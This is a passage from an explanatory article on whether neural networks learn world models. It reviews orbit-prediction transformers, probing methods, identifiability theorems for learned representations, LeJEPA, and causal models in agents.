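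Results were similar in a simulated building, where a network saw images from a camera that could move in four directions. With ordinary training, it picked the right image for 50% of the held-out moves that reversed another move, but shifting the pixels of the previous image scored 41%. Accuracy fell to chance when the network had to predict the location instead. Networks that did not see the intermediate images reached 83% when predicting images and 94% when predicting locations.

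Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned existing language models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on family relations among renamed people. Models trained on sentences that name the person in between, such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", could infer about 1% of the missing relations. When the training sentences left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", the models reached 73% on grandparents and 45% on predecessors and successors. They still could not infer children from parents. A parent may have several children, and in a small artificial family tree, giving each parent a 10% chance of a second child reduced accuracy from 99% to 63%.

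## Planetary orbits predicted with and without Newton's laws

In the artificial worlds, a single rule connected hundreds of separate transitions, and laws of physics connect far more. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and his ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, which can also be used to calculate things that the ellipses alone do not give, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law.

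### A transformer trained on simulated orbits

The data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with one sun and one to ten planets. The suns had between half and five times the mass of ours, and no planet had more than a thousandth of a solar mass. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the sun's, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. The network's input was the x and y coordinates of each body, taken every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest.

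Coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the earth to the sun). Vafa and colleagues divided this range into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, and made each bin a token. The model, a transformer with 109 million parameters, predicted a planet's next position by giving a probability to each bin. They trained it on 20 billion tokens to minimise log loss. They also tried continuous coordinates with squared error, but the bins worked better.

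The model's forecasts for new solar systems were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicts no movement. At the longest horizon in the paper, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

A network can lower its loss by keeping most of the information needed to apply Newton's law. Two successive positions give a planet's velocity, and the size and period of its orbit give the mass of the sun. The planet's own mass barely affects its path. A heavier planet makes the sun wobble more, but in these systems the wobble is nearly always smaller than one bin. Because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, the training data barely constrain the size of that force. A fair test of whether the network has learned Newton's law has to allow for this.

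### The inductive bias probe

In their main test, the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues train a network further on a small amount of new data and examine what it learns, rather than inspecting its activations. A scientist who understands a system can generalise from a few observations, and how a network generalises should likewise depend on its world model.

The test requires a candidate world model, meaning a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. One of the paper's examples, called a lattice, is like the earlier lift but has five floors and can also stay where it is. The states are the floors, so the inputs "up" and "up, up, down" belong to the same state.

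To run the probe, they toss a coin for each floor to label it 0 or 1. They then take 100 histories, label each one according to the floor it ends on, and fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the labels. Next, they use the copy to label other histories. They do this 100 times, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy each time, and calculate two scores:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = P(different answers | different states)

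A network that generalised by floor would give "up" and "up, up, down" the same label every time, so its R-IB would be perfect. D-IB is needed because a network that gave every history the same label would also have a perfect R-IB. When coin tosses assign the labels, two floors get the same label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. The scores do not measure accuracy, because the right answer may be undetermined. If none of the 100 histories ends on floor 4, either label is acceptable for that floor as long as the network uses it consistently.

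The state of an orbit is continuous and consists of positions, velocities and masses. Each small data set used a random linear function of this state as its output. For every pair of orbits, Vafa and colleagues compared the distance between the network's predictions with the distance between those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The two distances should match if the network generalises from Newton's state, but they matched poorly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

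This continuous version of the test is less neutral than the one with floors. Given the sun's mass, an ellipse and the planet's place on it contain the same information as position and velocity. But a function that is linear in velocity is not linear in the measurements of the ellipse. A network that described every orbit correctly as an ellipse, and generalised smoothly in those measurements, might therefore get a low score.

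### Force predictions that follow no simple law

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. They rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length one, which removes the planet's unknown mass. The correct answer for each planet is then an arrow that points at the sun and gets shorter with the square of its distance from the sun. The network predicted the forces poorly. An oracle that averaged the two most similar labelled states predicted them well from the same labels, so 1% was enough for a learner that started with the right state.

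They then fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in a larger set of 10,000 solar systems. For each test system they included two labelled moments, from which a learner could work out the planet's mass. To find out what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the numbers. With the oracle's predictions, the search found the true law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², in all five samples they tried. With the network's predictions, it found a different formula each time, including

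F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That seems too strong. According to their appendix, the five samples are random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so a single function produced them all. The search returns an unrelated formula for each draw, most likely because no short formula fits.

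The forces in these systems also differ by a factor of up to about a billion. Squared error depends mostly on the largest forces, so a fine-tuned model could have a low loss and still make large relative errors on most of them. This might explain part of the failure on force sizes, but not the inaccurate force arrows, because the arrows were rescaled for each orbit. Hidden planet masses are not the main problem either. The search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in a variant with two bodies of similar mass, where both bodies move visibly and both masses can be inferred from the orbits.

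Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the task to three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text certainly included Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

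### Othello boards sorted by their legal moves

The probe gave mixed results for both the lift and Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on each task: a transformer, two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). The networks' most probable move was always legal in the five-storey lift and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

| Network | Lift, R-IB | Lift, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
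|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer with no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All five kinds of network did well when the lift had only two floors, but their scores fell as the number of floors rose. In Othello, training on moves lowered D-IB for every kind of network. A transformer that had learned to play legal moves was more likely to treat different boards alike than an untrained one.

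It was especially likely to do so when the boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. In the lift, where the three middle floors all allow the same moves, the figures were 0.63 and 0.71. The other four networks showed the same pattern in both settings. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the networks often wrote a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

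The training loss is a plausible explanation. A network has to keep track of the floor to detect when the lift reaches the top, but its final layer can drop distinctions that matter only for later predictions, as happened in Shai and colleagues' small transformer. If fine-tuning relies mainly on the information in that layer, the fine-tuned network's answers will tend to depend on which moves are legal.

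Other parts of the network do retain information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on Othello games to predict which colour had more discs after each move, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores did better on three tasks of this kind, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for accuracy. They report only the size of each correlation, not its sign. Recalculating the correlations from their published scores for all ten networks, five trained and five untrained, gives the same sizes but negative signs. The main cause is the untrained RNN, which has by far the best combined probe score but is worst or nearly worst at every task. The correlations are therefore no evidence that the probe predicts success on new tasks.

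### Bins that start out unrelated

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. They first suspected the bins. A transformer converts each bin's token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is random at the start of training. The embeddings of neighbouring bins are therefore initially no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn the bins' order from the data.

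Log loss does little directly to help a model learn which bins are close together. If a planet lands in bin 3,000, the loss is the same whether the model put the rest of the probability on a neighbouring bin or on one 40 AU away.

Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the original network and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. That corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they plotted the probe's predictions for a circular orbit, the points formed four blurred clouds instead of a circle.

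Liu and colleagues think the network's poor map of positions prevents it from learning gravity, because the force depends on distance. But the network's forecasts were accurate to a small fraction of an AU, so its later layers must have had better information about position than a linear probe of the embeddings can extract. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored in a nonlinear form. The poor map probably made the law harder to learn, but it does not prove that the network could not work out distances.

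They studied the effect of bins with a simpler source, a point that moves back and forth in a sine wave. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to the formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The formula was fitted to networks with at most 1,024 bins. With 7,000 bins, the map improved more slowly as the data approached 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more than enlarging the embeddings, although too few bins make the forecasts coarse.

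Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, since nearby positions are nearby numbers from the start, but they introduce another. When a network forecasts many steps ahead, it uses its own earlier forecasts as input, and small errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while still scoring the network on the true next position. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better long-run forecasts than bins at every data size they tried. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins on large data sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred bins.

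### A context of two positions or a hundred

Whether the network encoded forces depended on both its coordinates and its context length, which is the number of past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of context length with one planet and a sun fixed at the origin. They spaced the positions 0.2 time units apart and kept GM, the product of the gravitational constant and the sun's mass, at 1.

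Two positions are enough for an approximate forecast from Newton's law. If r(t) is the planet's position and Δ the time between observations,

r(t+Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δ) − Δ² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. For example, suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

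With 100 positions, a network can instead compute the whole ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. One set was the size of the force and its two components. The other was the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is.

| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
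|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian.

These labels are based only on probes, and each figure comes from the layer where the probe did best. Liu and colleagues do not report editing the networks' internal representations, as was done with Othello-GPT's board, so it is unclear whether the networks use the forces and ellipses that the probes found. They also did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so we do not know whether the short-context network could learn to predict forces from a few labels, which the original network could not do.

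Both methods require a researcher to have a candidate law or structure in mind already. Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses because Kepler had found them, and they point out that a linear probe cannot discover a law nobody has thought of. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limit. They had to think of grouping Othello boards by legal moves before they could test whether networks group them that way.

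### The lower error belonged to the ellipses

Longer contexts gave lower errors on long-run forecasts. Selecting the better forecaster would therefore favour the network that fits ellipses over the one that encodes the force. Unlike the two models of sleep and mood, these networks differ in loss, and the one that encodes the mechanism that generated the data has the higher loss.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. In the formula for two positions, an error of 0.01 in the current position becomes an error of about 0.02 in the next one. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions can average out such errors. On this explanation, the ellipse network predicts better because it estimates the planet's position and speed more accurately, not because ellipses are a better theory than gravity. A forecaster who knew Newton's law and used all 100 positions would predict at least as well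 as either network.

The short context is an added condition that makes a force representation more likely but forecasts less accurate. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's law needs only a position and a velocity. Prediction error alone would not have led them to this choice.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, give further evidence that selecting by loss is unreliable. They trained transformers with 7,000 bins, much like the original network, on 100,000 systems with one planet each. In one experiment, they added a second training objective, predicting how the network's hidden state for a planet would change by the next observation, and chose its weight by next-token loss on held-out data. For networks that predicted positions relative to the star, the chosen weight reduced that loss from 0.266 to 0.212. But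 in four new training runs, long-run forecasts had an average squared error of 0.238 AU² with this weight and 0.125 AU² without the extra objective. They chose the weight from a single run, so chance may have played a part.

Improving the model's long-run forecasts did not make each planet's acceleration easier to recover from its activations. Christou and colleagues added a component that calculates how the bodies move relative to one another, which reduced the long-run error from 0.203 to 0.063 AU². They then trained linear probes to predict each planet's acceleration from the activations. With or without the new component, the probes' error was about 99% of the error from always predicting zero acceleration.

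### Questions on which ellipses and forces differ

An ellipse also accurately describes the orbit of one planet around one sun. With GM fixed at 1, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse. For example, a planet at distance 1 that moves at speed 1.1, at right angles to the direction of the sun, follows an ellipse with a semi-major axis of 1.27. The ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel also determine its velocity. Both networks therefore represent something accurate about the orbits in their training data, and they should differ in accuracy only when something changes.

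The force network should do better after a collision that suddenly changes the planet's velocity, because two observations later its whole context comes from the new orbit. The other network's context mixes two ellipses until 100 observations have passed, and it was never trained on such a mixture.

A change in the sun's mass is hard for the force network to handle, despite its name. If the mass doubles, the planet can still follow the same ellipse, but it goes round about 1.4 times as fast. A network that sees only two positions cannot work out the mass, so it will apply half the force it should. A third position would be enough to measure how sharply the path bends. A network with 100 positions has the information it needs, but it may not have learned to use it, because GM was 1 in every training example. Liu and colleagues found that the short-context network represents the pull of one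 particular sun at each position, but not a law that relates force to mass.

If a second planet pulls on the first, the orbits are no longer exact ellipses. Newton's law still applies, and we can calculate the first planet's motion by adding the two forces on it. Someone who had extracted the force from the network could do the same, but the network has no input for another body and has never added two forces.

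Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would generalise much better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Christou and colleagues came closer to testing it, though with different networks. They fine-tuned their transformers on 25 labelled forces for each of several orbits around a star of one solar mass, then doubled the star's mass and tested them without further training. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for the right direction and averages 0 for random ones. The plain transformer scored 0.34 before the change and 0.27 after it, and the best of nine versions scored 0.54 and 0.41. The force points at the star whatever its mass, so a network with the right law would score 1 both times. The low scores before the change fit Vafa and colleagues' finding about forces. But both stars were heavier than any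 in the original training data, and each version had only one original training run.

Christou and colleagues also added a second planet that exerts no gravitational pull, so the first planet's true orbit stayed the same. The plain transformer's squared error for the first planet rose from 5.5 to 197 AU². Its predictions were already poor without the second planet, since predicting that the first planet stays where it is gives an error of 5.1. The error of a version that used positions relative to the star rose from 0.66 to 5.0. No training example had contained a second planet, and evidently neither network had learned that one planet's path can be independent of another's.

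Running the network separately on each planet removed the problem. But this works only because the researchers knew the planets did not interact, and it would give wrong answers for planets that do. Christou and colleagues did not test planets that pull on each other or compare a two-position context with a long one.

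## Latent variables behind observations

The researchers who tested the orbit networks had generated the data themselves, so they knew which quantities to look for. Outside simulations, nobody has a full list of these quantities. A network receives images, text or sensor readings, and its training objective may or may not force it to recover the latent variables that produced them. Matching the distribution of the observations does not guarantee that it will, even with unlimited data. The known guarantees also require conditions such as pairs of observations of the same changing scene, or good performance after many interventions or on many goals.

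### Why observations alone can leave the variables mixed

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the task of recovering independent latent variables from observations that mix them. Suppose every photograph in a collection shows a ball on a table, and the photographs differ only in the ball's position, z₁, and the lamp's brightness, z₂. The two are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution. The camera turns them into an image x = g(z₁, z₂), where g is a complicated function that the learner doesn't know.

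Now rotate the two variables by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. A second model can therefore use u₁ and u₂ as its latent variables, undo the rotation, and then apply g. It generates every image with the same probability as the first model, so the two have the same log loss on every data set.

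Each latent variable in the second model mixes position and brightness. For example, the image with z₁ = z₂ = 1 has u₁ = 1.41 and u₂ = 0. Turning up the lamp changes one variable in the first model and both in the second.

The same problem arises with other continuous distributions, because we can convert each variable to a normal one, rotate, and convert back. If the latent variables are uniform between 0 and 1, the pair (0.84, 0.84) becomes (1, 1), then (1.41, 0), and finally (0.92, 0.50). The new variables are again independent and uniform. If g is linear and the learner is restricted to linear functions, it can separate non-Gaussian variables, because these conversions are not linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it cannot do so without such a restriction.

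Locatello and colleagues prove a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates depends on only one latent variable. For any set of two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many other models give the same distribution of observations using latent variables that each depend on all the original ones. A method that uses only the observations therefore cannot produce a representation that is disentangled for all of these models.

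The theorem covers arbitrary functions g, but real cameras and scenes are not arbitrary. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that real data may have structure that the theorem does not account for, and that a learner may favour the unmixed solution. In that case, recovering the latent variables depends on the learner's inductive bias, and the loss does not show whether it has succeeded.

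### Equal predictions, equal final layers

Language models and most classifiers do not model their inputs. They give probabilities to outputs, and for these there is a positive theorem. The network converts an input x into a list of M numbers, r(x), which is its final-layer representation. It also stores a list of M numbers, v(y), for each possible output y, such as each token. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

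p(y | x) = exp(r(x) · v(y)) / Σ exp(r(x) · v(y′))

The sum runs over all outputs y′. If we compare any output y with a fixed output y₀, the sum cancels:

ln( p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ) = r(x) · (v(y) − v(y₀))

Suppose M of the difference vectors v(y) − v(y₀) are linearly independent. The log odds of those outputs then give M linear equations in M unknowns, which determine r(x). A second network with identical predictions has the same log odds, and these are linear functions of its own representation, r′(x). So r(x) = A r′(x), with the same matrix A for every input. If the representations also span all M dimensions, A is invertible. These two requirements are called the diversity condition, and Roeder and colleagues proved this result in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). The networks must have the same M and the same outputs, but their architectures can otherwise differ.

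The condition is easy to meet when there are many more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens, and its representation has on the order of a thousand dimensions. *All or None* (2024) gives an example where the condition fails. Three tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of r(x) adds the same amount to all three scores, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. A second network can add a wave to that coordinate and make the same predictions, although no linear map connects the two representations.

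The theorem concerns agreement between networks. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes this from recovery of the true latent variables, which it calls structural identifiability. Two perfect predictors have equivalent final layers because both encode the log odds of the next output, but the log odds may leave out much of the source's state. In the cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit, the pasts 01 and 10 leave the source in different states but have the same next-digit forecast. If the diversity condition holds, every perfect predictor must therefore give both pasts the same final representation.

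Even when the log odds contain all the information about a latent state, a linear probe may not recover it exactly. For the factory inspector, the log odds of a defect are 0 if the machine is certainly worn, −0.85 if it is equally likely to be worn or sound, and −2.20 if it is certainly sound. Equal changes in the inspector's belief correspond to unequal changes in the final layer, so recovering the belief exactly from that layer requires a nonlinear function.

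### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations. The paper gives examples of pairs of networks whose representations are far from linearly related, even though the KL divergence between their predictions is arbitrarily small.

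A small version of the construction has four labels and two dimensions. In the first network, the output vectors for cat, dog, car and truck point north, east, south and west, and all have length ρ. An image's representation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's output vector. The second network swaps the directions for dog and car, for both the output vectors and the image representations.

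No linear map can turn the first set of representations into the second, because a linear map always sends opposite points to opposite points. Cats are opposite cars in the first network but opposite dogs in the second.

Both networks give the right label the highest probability, which increases with ρ. They differ only in which wrong label they rank as least likely. For a cat, the first network gives the lowest probability to "car" and the second to "dog". These probabilities shrink so fast as ρ grows that the KL divergence goes to zero.

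| Length of output vectors | Probability of the right label | KL divergence (nats) | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 99.98% | 0.0011 | 12.7 |
| 18 | 99.999997% | 0.0000003 | 25.5 |

(The last column compares the networks' scores before the softmax, which are called logits. It is the square root of the average, over inputs, of the summed squared differences between them.)

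Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the vectors from 3 to 18 in their own simulation, and the KL divergence fell from 0.887 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 when a linear map connects them, never rose above 0.001. If every input in a data set has only one label, both networks can also have a log loss as close to zero as we like.

The difference barely affects log loss, just as errors on rare inputs barely affect it, because rare cases get little weight. KL divergence weights each label by its probability, but the geometry of the final layer depends on the odds between all the labels, including those that almost never occur.

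Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This rearrangement resembles the one in the proof, but the networks' predictions were far from equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.13. The experiment therefore again shows only that training runs with similar losses can produce different representations.

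### Stricter distances and wider networks

To guarantee similar representations, we need a distance that also counts differences between very small probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues define one that compares log probabilities, scaled by how much they vary across inputs and labels, so the difference between one in a million and one in a billion matters. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Since that measure cannot exceed 1, the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 in two dimensions and 0.0005 in 1,000. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

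A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses the simpler logit distance and proves that a small value guarantees similar representations. It also shows how little KL divergence can guarantee. If both networks give every output a probability of at least τ, then

(logit distance)² ≤ 4 (ln τ)² / τ × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, the upper bound on the squared logit distance would then be about 23,000.

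The same paper tested this with distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's outputs. The data were artificial pictures of birds from 33 classes, and each picture also had one of 33 attributes, such as a crest of a certain colour. The researchers had trained the teacher so that a linear probe could read both the class and the attribute. Students trained to minimise KL divergence identified the class at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes of their representations identified the attribute only slightly more often than chance (about 3%). When students were trained to minimise absolute differences between logits instead, the probes' accuracy on the attribute came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

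The comparison does not isolate the effect of a small KL divergence. The students trained on logits also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the second group had not reached the minimum of their loss. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how easily gradient descent can minimise each loss.

Larger networks may have less of this problem. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points on a plane by direction, with 20 random seeds for each width from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept the networks with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks learned distributions that were closer to each other under the stricter distance, and more similar representations. The loss does not require this, so it seems to be an inductive bias. Roeder and colleagues had reported a similar trend as models and data sets grew.

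### Pairs of views in LeJEPA

A learner that sees each photograph of the ball in isolation cannot tell a straight version of the latent variables from a curved one. Two photographs taken a moment apart also show how the variables change. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain assumptions this extra information is enough to recover the variables up to a rotation.

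LeJEPA is a method for training an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. It trains on pairs of related views, such as nearby video frames, and does not use log loss or predict pixels. One part of the objective makes the two representations in each pair as similar as possible. The encoder could achieve this by giving every image the same representation, so a second part pushes the overall distribution of representations towards a standard normal with independent coordinates.

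The theorem assumes a world whose latent variables are independent of one another, change independently, and have the same distribution in both views. Each variable's new value is a function of its old value plus independent noise. In the main case, the variables are standard normal and

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise is also standard normal and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. An unknown function g, which may be highly nonlinear, turns the variables into images. Let h(z) be the encoder's representation of the image that z produces. Because each coordinate of h has variance 1, its expected squared difference between the views is 2 minus twice its correlation between them. Minimising the difference therefore maximises the correlation.

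Any nonlinear part of h lowers this correlation. Functions of a normal variable split into uncorrelated parts called Hermite polynomials: a linear part proportional to z, a quadratic part proportional to z² − 1, a cubic part proportional to z³ − 3z, and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ between the views. For the quadratic part, the covariance of z² and z′² is 2ρ² and each has variance 2, so the correlation is ρ². In general, the part of degree d has correlation ρᵈ. If the parts account for shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of a coordinate's variance, its correlation is

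w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Since the shares sum to one, the correlation is at most ρ, and it equals ρ only if the coordinate is entirely linear. If ρ is 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2. If 10% of the coordinate's variance is quadratic and the rest is linear, the correlation falls to 0.891 and the loss rises to 0.218.

At the minimum, every coordinate is therefore a linear function of the latent variables. The coordinates are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the linear map can only be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

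For the ball and the lamp, this guarantee rules out curved versions of position and brightness, but u₁ and u₂ still achieve the minimum, so the representation can still mix the two variables. Klindt and colleagues regard this rotation as harmless because a linear probe can undo it. They also prove that it does not affect planning if rotation leaves the costs unchanged, as it does when the aim is to minimise the distance to a goal. However, the rotation matters to someone who wants to know which coordinate the lamp controls.

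### Why the latent variables must be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. In the class of worlds they consider, if every encoder that minimises the loss is linear in the latent variables, those variables must be Gaussian.

The proof uses the fact that the best coordinate is the function φ of a latent variable that changes most slowly over time. When a variable with density p changes continuously under constant noise, this function satisfies, in suitable units,

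φ″ + (ln p)′ φ′ = −λφ

where λ is the function's rate of change. The slowest function is always monotonic, so it keeps the values in order, but it may stretch some parts of the range and compress others. For it to be linear, φ must equal z − μ for some constant μ. Then φ″ is 0 and φ′ is 1, so (ln p)′ = −λ(z − μ). Integrating gives ln p as a constant minus λ(z − μ)²/2, which is the logarithm of a normal density.

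Klindt and colleagues point out that this inverts the classical result for linear mixing, where the Gaussian is the one distribution whose variables cannot be separated. But linear ICA is meant to recover the individual variables, while the LeJEPA theorem allows any rotation of them. Gaussian variables are inseparable in linear ICA because of this same rotational ambiguity.

### Near-minimum loss and robot trajectories

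Unlike KL divergence in the softmax case, a LeJEPA loss close to the minimum guarantees a representation close to linear. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds its minimum for the representation's total variance, and let ε measure how far the coordinates are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation Q, possibly with a reflection, satisfies

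expected squared distance between h(z) and Qz ≤ D + (ε + D)²

In the example with a 10% quadratic share, δ is 0.018, so D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. The actual error is about 0.103. The same δ guarantees less when the views are nearly identical. At ρ = 0.99, D would be 0.91, because even a strongly curved coordinate changes little between such views.

On artificial data that met the assumptions, a linear map from the method's representation recovered up to 2,048 latent variables with an R² above 0.999. Across distributions of different shapes, recovery was best when the latent variables were Gaussian.

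Klindt and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained encoders on pictures of a simulated two-joint robot arm, with the joint angles as latent variables. R² reached 0.95 when the angles were drawn from the Gaussian process. But when they came from the trajectories of a robot that had learned to reach for targets, the angles linearly explained at most half of the variation in the representation.

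Linear probes in the other direction, from the representation to the two angles, did better, with an R² of 0.80 and 0.78 when the frames in a pair were eight steps apart. The representation therefore contained much of the information about the angles, but also a lot of variation that was not linear in them. The trajectories broke more than one assumption, because the angles were not Gaussian and one joint changed faster than the other. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the loss came from the shape of the distribution.

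Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data by exploration that resembles a random walk, because a robot pursuing goals visits only a small part of the possible states. The taxi networks had a similar problem, and the one trained on random walks learned the best map. But nobody can check from observations alone whether a real source's latent variables are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues argue that the variables that matter for a task often combine many small influences, which tends to make them roughly Gaussian, but they accept that this argument is not evidence.

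### Agents that adapt to interventions

Intervening on the lamp would show which combination of coordinates represents its brightness. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead ask what an agent must have learned if it already makes good decisions after a wide range of interventions.

The agent observes some variables, knows which intervention has taken place, and makes one decision, which does not affect the environment. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the expected utility it achieves. The interventions may change any variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and may be random mixtures of several changes. Some changes must alter the best decision, since otherwise the agent could ignore them all.

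Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The result is exact for an agent with no regret, except in finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average. For an agent with small regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

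The models of sleep and mood show how decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent bets on whether someone's mood will be low or good. With probability q, researchers set the mood to good directly, and otherwise they keep the person awake. If bad sleep causes low mood, as in model A, the chance of a low mood is 0.8(1 − q). The best bet changes from low to good when this falls to a half, at q = 0.375. If low mood causes bad sleep, as in model B, the chance is 0.5(1 − q), so good is the better bet for any positive q. By varying q and finding where the agent's bet changes, an observer can calculate the probability, implied by those bets, of a low mood after a night of enforced wakefulness.

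Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. Observations of sleep and mood fit both causal directions equally well, so a learner with only those observations cannot guarantee low regret after all interventions. Additional data can help even if they omit the outcome of interest. If researchers improve people's moods and record only their sleep, a change in sleep would show that mood affects it.

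The premise is also very strong, since an agent that decides well after every possible intervention on every relevant variable is, by definition, already close to having a causal model. Richens and Everitt find the result surprising because the agent's decisions respond only to expected utility, yet are enough to identify the causal relations among all the variables upstream of it. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer interventions to have learned some of these relations, but the theorem does not establish which.

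### Agents that achieve many goals

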